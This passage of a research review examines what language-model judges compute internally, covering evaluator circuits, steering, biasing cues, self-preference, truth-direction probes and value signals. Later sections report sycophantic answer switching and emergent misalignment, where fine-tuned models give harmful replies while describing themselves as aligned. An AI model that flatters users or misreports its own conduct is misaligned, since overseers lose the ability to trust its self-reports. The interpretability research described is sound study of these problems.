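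Gemma-3-12B's two circuits for judging grammar, one for ratings and one for labels, contain 17 attention heads. Three belong to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit. The three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers, where they mostly move information from the end of the instruction to the position of the verdict. Eight of the nine rating-only heads are in layers 6 to 26, and several of them carry information from the sentence to the instruction. This differs from the order that the term "evaluator" suggests, in which some components work out how good the item is and others then format the result. In this task, the shared heads seem to be the last stage of delivering the verdict rather than the place where the model evaluates the sentence. Any shared evaluation probably happens in the MLP blocks that also belong to both circuits.

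The similarity task fits the proposal better. It has ten shared heads, some in layers 20 to 26, and one of these attends to the words that distinguish the second sentence from the first.

Which components count as shared also depends on the search method. For the inference task, a slower method that tests connections one at a time produced circuits that shared only 2% to 3% of their edges and 16% to 31% of their components with those from attribution patching. Both edge figures are above chance, but this comparison used only ten pairs of items.

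### Moving a rating into a yes-or-no prompt

If the latent evaluator holds a verdict that does not depend on the format, it should be possible to move that verdict from one prompt to another. The experiment went like this:

1. The model reads a good item in the rating prompt, and the researchers save the activity of the latent evaluator's components.
2. The model reads a bad item in the label prompt, where it would normally answer "No" or give another negative label.
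3. The researchers overwrite the same components with the saved activity and check whether the answer becomes "Yes", or "Entailment" in the inference task.

The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0% |
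| Inference | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Similarity | 100% | 5.1% | – | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Reviews | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Helpfulness | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

The transfer works very well in Qwen2.5-7B. On the helpfulness task, it raised the average probability of "Yes" from 1.6% to 96.9%. The model never answered "5", so the transferred activity did not simply carry the rating's digit. In the other four models, 11 of the 19 results are below 10%.

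Even the successful transfers may have carried over the evaluation, or they may have replaced the bad item with the good one, which the model then evaluated afresh. The second explanation is possible because the latent evaluator includes early MLP blocks that encode the input. A useful control would transfer activity from a badly rated item, which should leave the "No" in place. Restricting the transfer to the last token would also help, because the activity there is less likely to contain a copy of the item.

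Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. They argue that on the inference task, the transferred verdict gets spread among three competing labels. But Qwen2.5-7B flipped 99.1% of its verdicts on that task, while Gemma-3-27B flipped none on grammar, which has only two labels. For such cases they suggest that formatters become more selective as models grow. They also mention that the evaluator's activity in these models may itself be specific to the format. If every failed transfer is attributed to the formatter, no result of this experiment could count against a shared evaluation.

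The reverse transfer, from a label prompt into a rating prompt, rarely changed the rating. EV rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations, but usually by very little. In all but two combinations, the most likely rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the forward transfer worked well, transferring a confident "Yes" on grammar lowered the average rating from 2.29 to 1.65.

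Steering gives the clearest evidence that format matters inside the evaluator. The researchers subtracted the evaluator's average activity on badly rated items from its average activity on well rated ones, then added the difference to its activity while it judged a different task. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the difference computed from grammar ratings raised the average inference rating from 2.75 to 4.94. The researchers tested random vectors of the same length in Gemma-3-12B, and these lowered ratings in all 20 runs.

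However, a direction from the yes-or-no version of the similarity task did not raise similarity ratings. It lowered them from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B and had no effect in Gemma-3-27B. So a direction transfers between different tasks with the same format, but not between two formats of the same task. Feldhus and colleagues see this as support for separate formatters. The result also fits a simpler account in which the steering vector partly encodes "the next token is a 5", which would raise the rating in any task that uses the scale.

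### How much evaluation the readout loses

Feldhus and colleagues suggest that a model's internal evaluation can be better than its stated verdict. For ratings, they compared several signals with human labels. One was the rating the model would output, and another was EV, which uses the probabilities of all five digits. A third came from a single direction in one attention head. They trained this direction to reproduce the model's own rating, without human labels.

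EV correlated with the human labels better than the stated rating did in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, and better than the internal direction did in 13. On helpfulness in Gemma-3-27B, the correlations were 0.522 for the stated rating, 0.542 for EV and 0.537 for the internal direction. So the final step loses some of the evaluation when it reduces the probabilities to one digit, but the output probabilities usually contain at least as much of the evaluation as this direction does. The researchers did not make the same comparison for yes-or-no verdicts, where a badly placed threshold can do more harm.

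The loss could be much greater in small models. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose Representation-as-a-Judge, a method that takes the judgment from a small model's hidden states and ignores what the model writes. They base it on the hypothesis that judging needs much less capacity than generating, because a judge only has to spot inconsistencies and errors, whereas a writer must plan a long text and keep it coherent.

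In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered mathematics and science questions. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including logic and factual accuracy. Four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then processed the answers, and probes were trained to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores from these four models' hidden states.

Probes on Qwen3-1.7B separated high scores (4 and 5) from low ones with F1 scores of 68% to 96%. The same model scored between 35% and 70% when it wrote its verdict. For example, the probe scored 84% and the written verdict scored 51% on the logic of answers to competition mathematics problems.

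The probes did far worse on new material. Within the two mathematics datasets, their F1 scores were 72% to 93%, but when Li and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, the scores fell to between 24% and 63%. They describe these scores as comparable to those within a dataset. In fact many of them are no better than a constant answer. The data contain equal numbers of each score from 1 to 5, so 60% of the answers count as low, and a probe that always predicts "low" has a weighted F1 of

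0.6 × (2 × 0.6 × 1) / (0.6 + 1) = 0.45

Six of the ten cross-dataset scores are 45% or lower. A general representation of quality should transfer better, even if the right threshold differs between datasets. The probes may instead have learned what bad answers look like in one dataset.

The experiment also compares two ways of reading a judgement from the same model, and the probe has the advantage of being trained on DeepSeek's scores. The comparison gives some evidence about readout, but little about whether judging needs less capacity than generating. A direct test would measure how well each small model solves the problems and judges the answers, and how both abilities change with size. The finding that models learn to verify new facts before they can produce them supports the hypothesis that judging needs less capacity. A counterexample is the models that could add 5 and 8 but missed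 a repeated error in the sum.

### Does judging have components of its own?

Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the latent evaluator also serves other purposes by setting the output of all its components to zero and measuring the model's knowledge. The table shows accuracy before and after the removal, with the average for three random, equally large sets of components in brackets. The clinical questions are four-option multiple-choice questions. In the completion task, the model continues statements such as "The capital of X is", and its first token must be correct.

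| Model | Components removed | Clinical questions | Fact completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 78% → 48% (20%) | 44.7% → 4.7% (3.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 76% → 47% (22%) | 62.7% → 5.7% (11.5%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 79% → 18% (56%) | 60.3% → 49.7% (62.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 88% → 85% (63%) | 62.3% → 54.0% (53.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 79% → 82% (80%) | 59.3% → 46.3% (62.3%) |

Feldhus and colleagues count the evaluator as entangled with knowledge only where removing it does more damage than removing random components. By this standard, the multiple-choice results show an entangled evaluator in Gemma-3-12B and a comparatively separate one in the other four models. Qwen2.5-7B could easily count as separate, though, because removing random components was enough to reduce it to guessing.

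Fact completion is the test closest to generating, because the prompt contains no answer to assess. Its results are less favorable to the idea of a separate evaluator. With the evaluator removed, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could complete hardly any facts. The researchers conclude that recall in these models does not pass through the evaluator, since random removal was about as harmful. But accuracy was so close to zero in both conditions that the test couldn't detect a specific connection between the evaluator and recall even if there were one. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effects of removing random sets varied too much to be informative. In both Gemma models, the evaluator clearly contributes to recall, because removing it lowered accuracy by 11 and 13 percentage points, while random removal did no harm.

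The name "evaluator" also fits badly with a result from Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't need these ten components to tell true claims from false ones. Removing them nearly eliminated the model's ability to complete facts, but its accuracy at judging whether factual claims were true went from 81.5% to 84.0%. Part of the reason may be that fact completion is more fragile, since the right token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, while a true-or-false verdict has only one alternative.

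In Gemma-3-12B, removing only the three shared attention heads lowered accuracy on the clinical questions from 79% to 63% but left fact completion unchanged at 60.0%. Removing three random heads caused no such drop. The shared heads therefore seem to matter for choosing among options that the prompt supplies, which resembles judging, but not for recalling a fact. The researchers do not report how removing just these three heads affects the judging tasks.

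Feldhus and colleagues also traced a circuit for answering yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, it contained 76% to 90% of the evaluator's components, when about 5% would be expected by chance. They suggest that such questions also involve evaluation, but the overlap could equally mean that much of the "evaluator" consists of components used for answering questions in general.

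Together, these tests do not establish a double dissociation. The evidence that judging collapses comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced activity along one connection after another with activity from the opposite item. They did not remove whole components and compare the damage to judging with the damage to recall, or remove a circuit for answering and test judging. They also did not test free writing, so it remains unknown whether a model without its latent evaluator could still write a good paragraph.

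### Cues that move the verdict

A verdict can also depend on cues unrelated to the answer's quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added such cues to answers and studied their effect inside the judge. Some cues were notes after the answer, such as a claim that only 19% of previous reviewers had rated it highly. Others named a prestigious or disreputable author, added or questioned citations, or changed the tone. The seven judges, which included GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 10.

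Unfavourable cues had more effect than favourable ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, notes about dissatisfied reviewers lowered the average score by 1.56 points, and even notes about satisfied reviewers lowered it by 0.46. A note that the author had carefully revised the answer raised it by about 0.8. Human raters shown the same changes rated the answers equally good. However, the prompts that Xu and colleagues print contain the response but have no place for the question. If the judges weren't given the question, they had unusually little to base their scores on apart from such cues.

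To find a direction for each cue, Xu and colleagues compared the judge's state at the last token with and without the cue, using only cases where the score changed by at least two points. They then added the direction while Llama-3.1-8B judged unaltered answers. As controls, they used directions from other cues and random directions, all of the same length. The table shows how far the scores moved, measured as the average number of points scores must shift to turn one distribution into the other.

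| Cue | Its own direction | Directions of other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Dissatisfied reviewers | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Disreputable author | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Unrevised answer | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The directions clearly affect the score, and they are partly specific to the cue. They also share something, which could be a general tendency towards low scores. The method makes this likely because it selects cases in which the score changed a lot. It would be informative to add a fourth column for a direction taken from answers that really are bad. If that direction worked as well as the other cues' directions, the shared part would just be the judge's ordinary signal for a poor answer.

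Most of the strongest effects came from large pushes in the last layer, where the model has little left to do except produce the score. But for the note about dissatisfied reviewers, a push about a fifteenth of that size at layer 7 still moved scores by 1.3 points, so the effect is not confined to the final step of producing the score.

Subtracting a direction also reduced the distortion in scoring, removing 45% to 54% of it on cases that had not been used to find the direction. The claim that subtraction restores fair scoring is therefore too strong. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer neutrally removed 9% to 15% of the distortion.

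These internal signals can help predict unfair scores. On three benchmarks kept out of training, a simple predictor using the cue directions predicted whether a score would drop with an AUC of 0.82. A language model that read only the text reached about 0.63. All these experiments measured scores, so they do not show whether the same directions affect the model's writing.

### Recognising and favouring one's own text

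When models judge text, they tend to favour text they wrote themselves. A network keeps no record of who wrote a text, so this bias has to come from the text's content and wording.

A judge may favour its own text because it recognises its own style. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people better than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own text rose or fell accordingly.

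Ackerman and Panickssery studied how a model recognises its own writing in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, published in 2025. The chat model could distinguish its own writing from human writing, but the base model could not, which suggests that the ability comes from post-training. They found a direction in the residual stream that was active when the model correctly recognised its own text. Adding this direction while the model read a text made the model treat the text as its own, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Applying it while the model was answering made the model claim or deny authorship. So one direction can affect both how a model processes a text and what it outputs about that text. But the outputs here were verdicts about authorship, so the experiment does not show that the direction also helps produce the model's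 writing style.

Recognising a text and favouring it may also use different directions. *Breaking the Mirror*, another paper from 2025, used steering to reduce unjustified preference for a model's own answers by up to 97%. The same steering had unstable effects when the model's own answer really was better, so the researchers infer that self-preference does not lie along a single direction.

A second explanation does not require the model to recognise its own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text the judging model found probable, whoever had written it. Models also use these probabilities to write, so on this account part of the signal that generates text directly affects the verdict. This would also help explain why Gemma 3 27B endorsed more of its own wrong trivia answers than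 of GPT-4o's, although its own errors came from harder questions. A judge with this bias would be lenient towards any fluent, predictable mistake, including one by another model trained on similar text.

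## Truthfulness directions in judging and in answering

A judge would do better to rely on a text's truth than on its probability. Since 2022, researchers have looked for a truth direction in the residual stream, one that separates true statements from false ones. If it also separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, generating and judging could share it as an evaluation signal.

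### Finding a truth direction

The simplest method averages the model's state over some true statements and subtracts the average over some false ones. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the last tokens of four sums had these invented states:

| Statement | State |
|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | (3, 1) |
| 2 + 9 = 11 | (5, 3) |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | (0, 2) |
| 2 + 9 = 14 | (2, 4) |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 3), so the truth direction is

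w = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1)

A statement's score is w · h. The two averages score 10 and 0, which puts the threshold at 5. If "7 + 6 = 13" has the state (4, 4), it scores 12 − 4 = 8 and counts as true.

*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) uses this recipe with 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements in four models. At each model's best layer, the direction separated new true statements from new false ones with an AUC of 0.977 to 0.990. The direction did not become reliable until layer 21 in a Llama model with 80 layers, and layer 20 in a Gemma model with 42 layers.

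Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a truth direction without labels. They showed the model both answers to each yes-or-no question and searched for a probe whose two probabilities added to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its opposite should. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labelled statements and took the difference between the model's average activations for true and false ones. Their directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures, which encouraged the belief that a model has one general truth direction.

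The truthfulness direction seems to be a property of the trained model rather than something the probe creates. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model.

### From statements to written answers

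A model processes the same text in the same way whoever wrote it, but its own mistakes are an unusual sample of false claims because they tend to be claims it would also rate as true. Researchers often use falsehoods such as "Berlin is the capital of France", which a capable model would rarely write. A direction could perfectly separate the researchers' true statements from their false ones and still miss most of the model's own errors.

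Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and applied them to questions and answers in Llama-3.1-8B. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they supplied one right and one wrong answer per question. For TriviaQA, they used 20 answers per question that the model had written. The probes transferred to both datasets, and on MMLU they generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

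In a practical test, Bao and colleagues used one probe to filter the model's trivia answers, 55.3% of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, so it accepted about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Gemma 3 27B was about as lenient when it judged its own trivia answers. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that a "truth" direction might track what the model would accept as true.

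Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this possibility on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered maths problems and questions about film actors eight times. Lu picked one right and one wrong answer to the same question, then asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each answer was correct. Only pairs with two confident verdicts stayed in the sample. They fall into four groups:

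| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The model's verdict on an answer is usually correct, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers mostly compares right answers the model accepts with wrong answers it rejects. That comparison can't show whether the probe tracks truth or the model's judgement. Cases where the verdict is mistaken can. A direction for truth should score right answers the model rejects above wrong answers it accepts, and a direction for the model's judgement should do the reverse.

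Lu computed one direction for each property from the average states of the four groups, at the last token of the answer:

judgement direction = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness direction = ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]

The table shows how well a direction Lu took from one subject ranked the B and C answers of the other. An AUC above 0.5 means the direction ranked them in the order its name implies.

| Model | Judgement, maths to films | Judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
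|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction transferred every time, while the correctness direction never did. Even a direction computed simply from the difference between right and wrong answers, without using any verdicts, ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. This happened in all eight transfers, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

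The correctness direction did worse than chance, which looks odd. This may be because an answer counts as endorsed if its "Yes" probability is at least 70%. Right answers may tend to be closer to 100%, in which case the comparison of A with C still contains some of the model's judgement.

The probe and the model's later verdict may both draw on a single estimate of whether an answer is right, so these results don't require two separate signals. B and C would then be the cases where that estimate is wrong. The results are evidence against a hidden truth signal that is more accurate than the model's verdict and works across subjects, at least for simple directions like these. Similarly, the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found after trivia answers correlated far more strongly with Gemma's verdict than with the truth.

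The judgement direction is also the best evidence in this literature for a signal common to written and supplied answers. Lu learned it from answers that the models had written, then applied it to MMLU and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), where Lu had inserted the answer letters. It ranked the B and C answers by the model's verdict in all 16 tests, with AUCs of 0.544 to 0.823. For written answers, the main pattern remained after Lu removed the part of the score that answer probability and length could explain, so the signal is not just the answer's token probability. But because Lu read the states only after the answer was complete, the test can't show whether the same direction helped to choose it.

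### Skills, layers and prompts

Probes trained to find errors in a model's own answers transfer less widely than the judgement direction. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) found that such probes worked mainly on tasks that needed similar skills to their training tasks. This is compatible with the judgement direction's wider transfer, because a probe trained on errors may have learned surface clues, such as half-finished answers, that are useless on another task.

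Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined how the truth direction depends on layer, task and prompt. They used four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the figures here are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. None of the statements they used came from the model itself.

The best layer depended on the kind of statement. For simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", a probe was almost perfect by layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 the direction partly tracked the form of the sentence and gave inverted results when the sentence contained "not". For arithmetic, good directions appeared much later, which fits the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, where the sum also appeared late.

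Truthfulness directions were weaker on harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities, though a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Arithmetic probes did well on statements with one operation and badly on those with three. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the model could judge these statements, so the probes may have failed on the hardest ones because the model itself did not evaluate them correctly.

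The prompt's effect is the most relevant result for judging. One condition used a bare statement, and another placed the statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truthfulness directions from these two conditions were almost at right angles, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the prompt asked for a judgement. Directions from differently worded requests for a judgement were closely aligned with one another.

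Asking for a judgement also improved transfer between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts when the model read bare statements, but its average AUC on those facts was 0.96 when the prompt included any of the requests. The request may prompt an evaluation that works the same way for sums and facts. Alternatively, because the model is about to give its verdict at "Answer:", the probe may have found a direction for "the next word is affirmative", which would transfer equally well. That direction would have to cover both "True" and "Yes", since the prompts varied in which they asked for. Either way, a direction found while a model reads passively may not be the one it uses to judge. Whether writing an answer resembles passive reading or judging in this respect remains untested.

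*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models keep geometrically independent subspaces for different kinds of correctness. It separates factual correctness from the plausibility of a sentence's ending, and both from the kind of truthfulness that TruthfulQA measures. Some of this separation is unsurprising, because the most plausible ending of a sentence isn't true in the way that a fact is. The angles are also hard to interpret, because directions from two sets of factual questions each worked on the other set even though the cosines between them were only 0.04 to 0.31.

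### Why ordinary angles mislead

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, define the Mahalanobis cosine, which corrects for how much activations vary along each dimension. For probe directions u and v, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / [ √(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv) ]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. It records how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. If Σ is the identity matrix, so that every dimension varies equally and independently, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

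An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Let u = (1, 5) and v = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is

(1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

so they point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose that activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second. The Mahalanobis cosine is

(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995

The probes differ only in the second dimension, along which activations hardly vary, so they rank almost all examples in the same order. Real activations also vary much more along some dimensions than others. In tests by Ying and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B's activations varied along effectively fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions. The other dimensions have almost no effect on a probe's scores, but because there are thousands of them, they can dominate an ordinary cosine.

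Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine accounted for 56% and was near zero for most pairs, including one with a transfer AUC of 0.99.

The close fit is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain separates true from false almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must do well too. Computing the measure also requires test data and a probe already trained on the test domain, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

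### From general to narrow directions

Ying and colleagues used their measure to study why truth probes only sometimes transfer. They collected true and false claims of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They inserted each claim as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact," except for the ethics claims. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but they transferred unevenly to replies that models had written in earlier tests of deception, such as a scenario about insider trading.

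Truth probes failed almost completely on sycophantic answers, which the model also wrote itself. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. The model switched to the user's option in 8.5% of cases. The researchers paired these answers with ones where the user agreed with the model's original choice. Truth probes barely separated the two kinds of answer, with an AUC of about 0.55, although a probe trained on such pairs separated them nearly perfectly.

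This could mean that the model represents a sycophantic answer differently from an ordinary falsehood. But the pairs also differ in whether the user contradicts the model, and the specialised probe may detect that disagreement. The expert's opinion may also change the model's own evaluation, in which case a probe for what the model endorses should classify the new answer as endorsed.

A further test shows how much a probe depends on its training labels. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary claims. Reversing its output would give about 0.72, so the probe had learned much of the ordinary distinction between true and false, but with the sign reversed.

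When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, it worked well on every one, including sycophancy. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. After removing several general directions and some that only a few domains shared, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the rest. They conclude that the same model contains a spectrum of truth directions, from general to narrow.

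This result settles part of the earlier dispute, because a failed transfer between two domains no longer shows that they have nothing in common. But the result doesn't show that the model uses a general notion of truth. A probe trained on every domain could be adding up several narrow directions, a possibility Ying and colleagues raise after finding that the narrow directions were better for steering. A search for a direction common to generating and judging has the same weakness, because a single probe trained on both tasks may succeed by combining two signals that the network keeps separate.

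### Harmful behaviour and self-assessment

Some fine-tuned models describe themselves in ways that don't match their behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow kinds of harmful material, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Such training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment.

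The copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice gave harmful replies and described themselves as similar to a misaligned AI system. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always described themselves as similar to an aligned one. Yet when these three models answered each question ten times, at least one reply was harmful on 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its harmful replies beside a harmless alternative, it picked the harmful one as its more likely reply only 14% of the time.

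The researchers computed one direction for the models' behaviour and another for their self-assessment. The behaviour direction was the difference between the average internal states for harmful and harmless replies. The self-assessment direction compared completions in which the model rated itself as misaligned with those in which it rated itself as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all six models. Probes for each property worked well on their own task, but their results on the other task were erratic and varied from model to model.

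Weckauff and colleagues infer that the models encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, and suggest that this is why a model's self-assessment can fail to match its behaviour. The angle between the two directions can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as close to 90 degrees in the three models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour.

Differences in the prompts and labels could produce much of the separation. One set of activations came from prose replies to questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and social issues, and the other from answers such as a label or a number on a scale. Because the researchers averaged over the tokens of each completion, the self-assessment probe could detect the rating from its text. The probe's AUC was already above 0.9 at layer 8, which fits this explanation. The labels also measured different things, since another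 language model graded how harmful a single reply was, while the self-assessments rated the whole model. The researchers also compared the directions using ordinary cosine similarity.

The failed transfer between tasks is stronger evidence than the angle, particularly because both kinds of probe did transfer between the six models. But the transfers between models kept the same questions and answer format, while the transfer between tasks changed both. The experiment therefore shows that a probe for harmful replies cannot replace a probe for self-descriptions. It leaves open whether a model evaluates its replies using the same features that make them harmful.

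Lu's design would be a fairer test because it applies both labels to the same answers at the same token. Weckauff and colleagues already have part of the data, since they showed models their own replies and asked them to predict how harmful a judge would find each one. They could fit one direction to the judge's scores and another to the model's predictions, using the model's state at the end of each reply, before any request for a rating. If the two directions still failed to transfer, different prompts could not explain the failure.

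## Value and reward signals inside language models

A truth direction applies to a complete statement. A model that is still working on a problem may not have an answer to judge yet, but its work so far can be more or less likely to lead to a correct one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this likelihood "value", and several groups have looked for it inside language models. A value signal could both guide generation and help evaluate the result, so it is one of the likelier representations for the two to share.

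### Value and temporal-difference error

Let s be the text so far, meaning the question plus whatever the model has written. If a right final answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of s is the expected reward when the model continues from there:

V(s) = E[ r | s ]

The value V(s) of a text s is the share of attempts that would end in a right answer if the model finished that text many times. Value depends on the model as well as the text, because a stronger model recovers from more bad starts. At the end of the question, before any answer, value equals P(IK), which Teplica and colleagues' probe estimated. Once the answer is complete, estimating value means estimating whether that answer is right.

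The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change in value over one step:

δₜ = γ · V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less and makes distant rewards count for less. At the last step, the actual reward replaces V(sₜ). In this invented example γ is 1, and the model solves a problem in three paragraphs:

| What the model writes | Value before | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
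| It picks a suitable method | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| It makes an arithmetic slip | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| It notices the slip and gives the right answer | 0.2 | 1 (the reward) | +0.8 |

The three errors add up to 0.6, the difference between the final reward and the starting value. If V is exact and γ is 1, the TD error averages to zero over everything the model might write next, because the earlier value already accounts for those possibilities. A large TD error therefore indicates a surprise. Neuroscientists describe the activity of dopamine cells in much the same way, as a reward prediction error.

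Some reinforcement learning methods give a network an explicit value output beside its text output (an actor-critic network). Ordinary language models have no such output, so researchers have to look for value in the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied temporal difference (TD) errors in Llama 3 70B as it learned from rewards given in its prompt, which is different from a model estimating its own chance of success.

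### What an ideal agent's probabilities contain

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) takes a theoretical reason to look for value in a network that only outputs token probabilities from a branch of reinforcement learning. In that branch, an ideal agent maximises reward while keeping its choices varied.

Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and continuing in the best way. For a language model, an action is the next token. In each state, the agent picks the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

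Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − τ · Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

The first sum is the expected return. The second part is the entropy of the choice multiplied by a temperature τ, and it is larger when the probabilities are more even. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the calculation needs a multiplier λ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

Q(s,a) − τ · log π(a|s) − τ − λ = 0

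So π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). Dividing by the total, Z(s) = Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), and taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/τ − log Z(s)

If we put these probabilities back into the agent's objective, it comes to τ · log Z(s). This is the best the agent can achieve from s, so it is the state's value (the "soft" value, since it includes the entropy term). Therefore

log π(a|s) = [ Q(s,a) − V(s) ] / τ

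The advantage of the action is Q − V. For this agent, a token's log-probability is already an evaluation of it, so one signal would serve both to choose and to evaluate.

But the value cancels out of the probabilities. Suppose τ is 0.1 and two possible tokens have Q values of 0.9 and 0.6. V is then 0.905, and the probabilities are 95% and 5%. On a much harder question, the Q values might be 0.4 and 0.1. V would drop to 0.405, but the probabilities would stay the same. The probabilities therefore rank the options but can't show whether all of them are bad. An agent could choose perfectly without computing V.

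Real models also differ from the ideal agent. Pre-training teaches them to imitate text, and later reinforcement learning only partly optimises reward. The V in the derivation assumes the best possible continuation, while a probe estimates the chance that the actual model succeeds. Xu and colleagues offer the argument as motivation and say that it isn't a proof. Finding out whether a model carries value information requires examining its activations.

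### Finding right answers partway through the reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (April 2025) tested whether the hidden states reveal which of these intermediate answers are correct. They split the reasoning of six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each piece and judged whether it was correct. Using these judgments, they trained a small probe to predict correctness from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece.

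On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.84. It did almost as well on easier school problems (0.83) but fell to 0.63 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67 on them.

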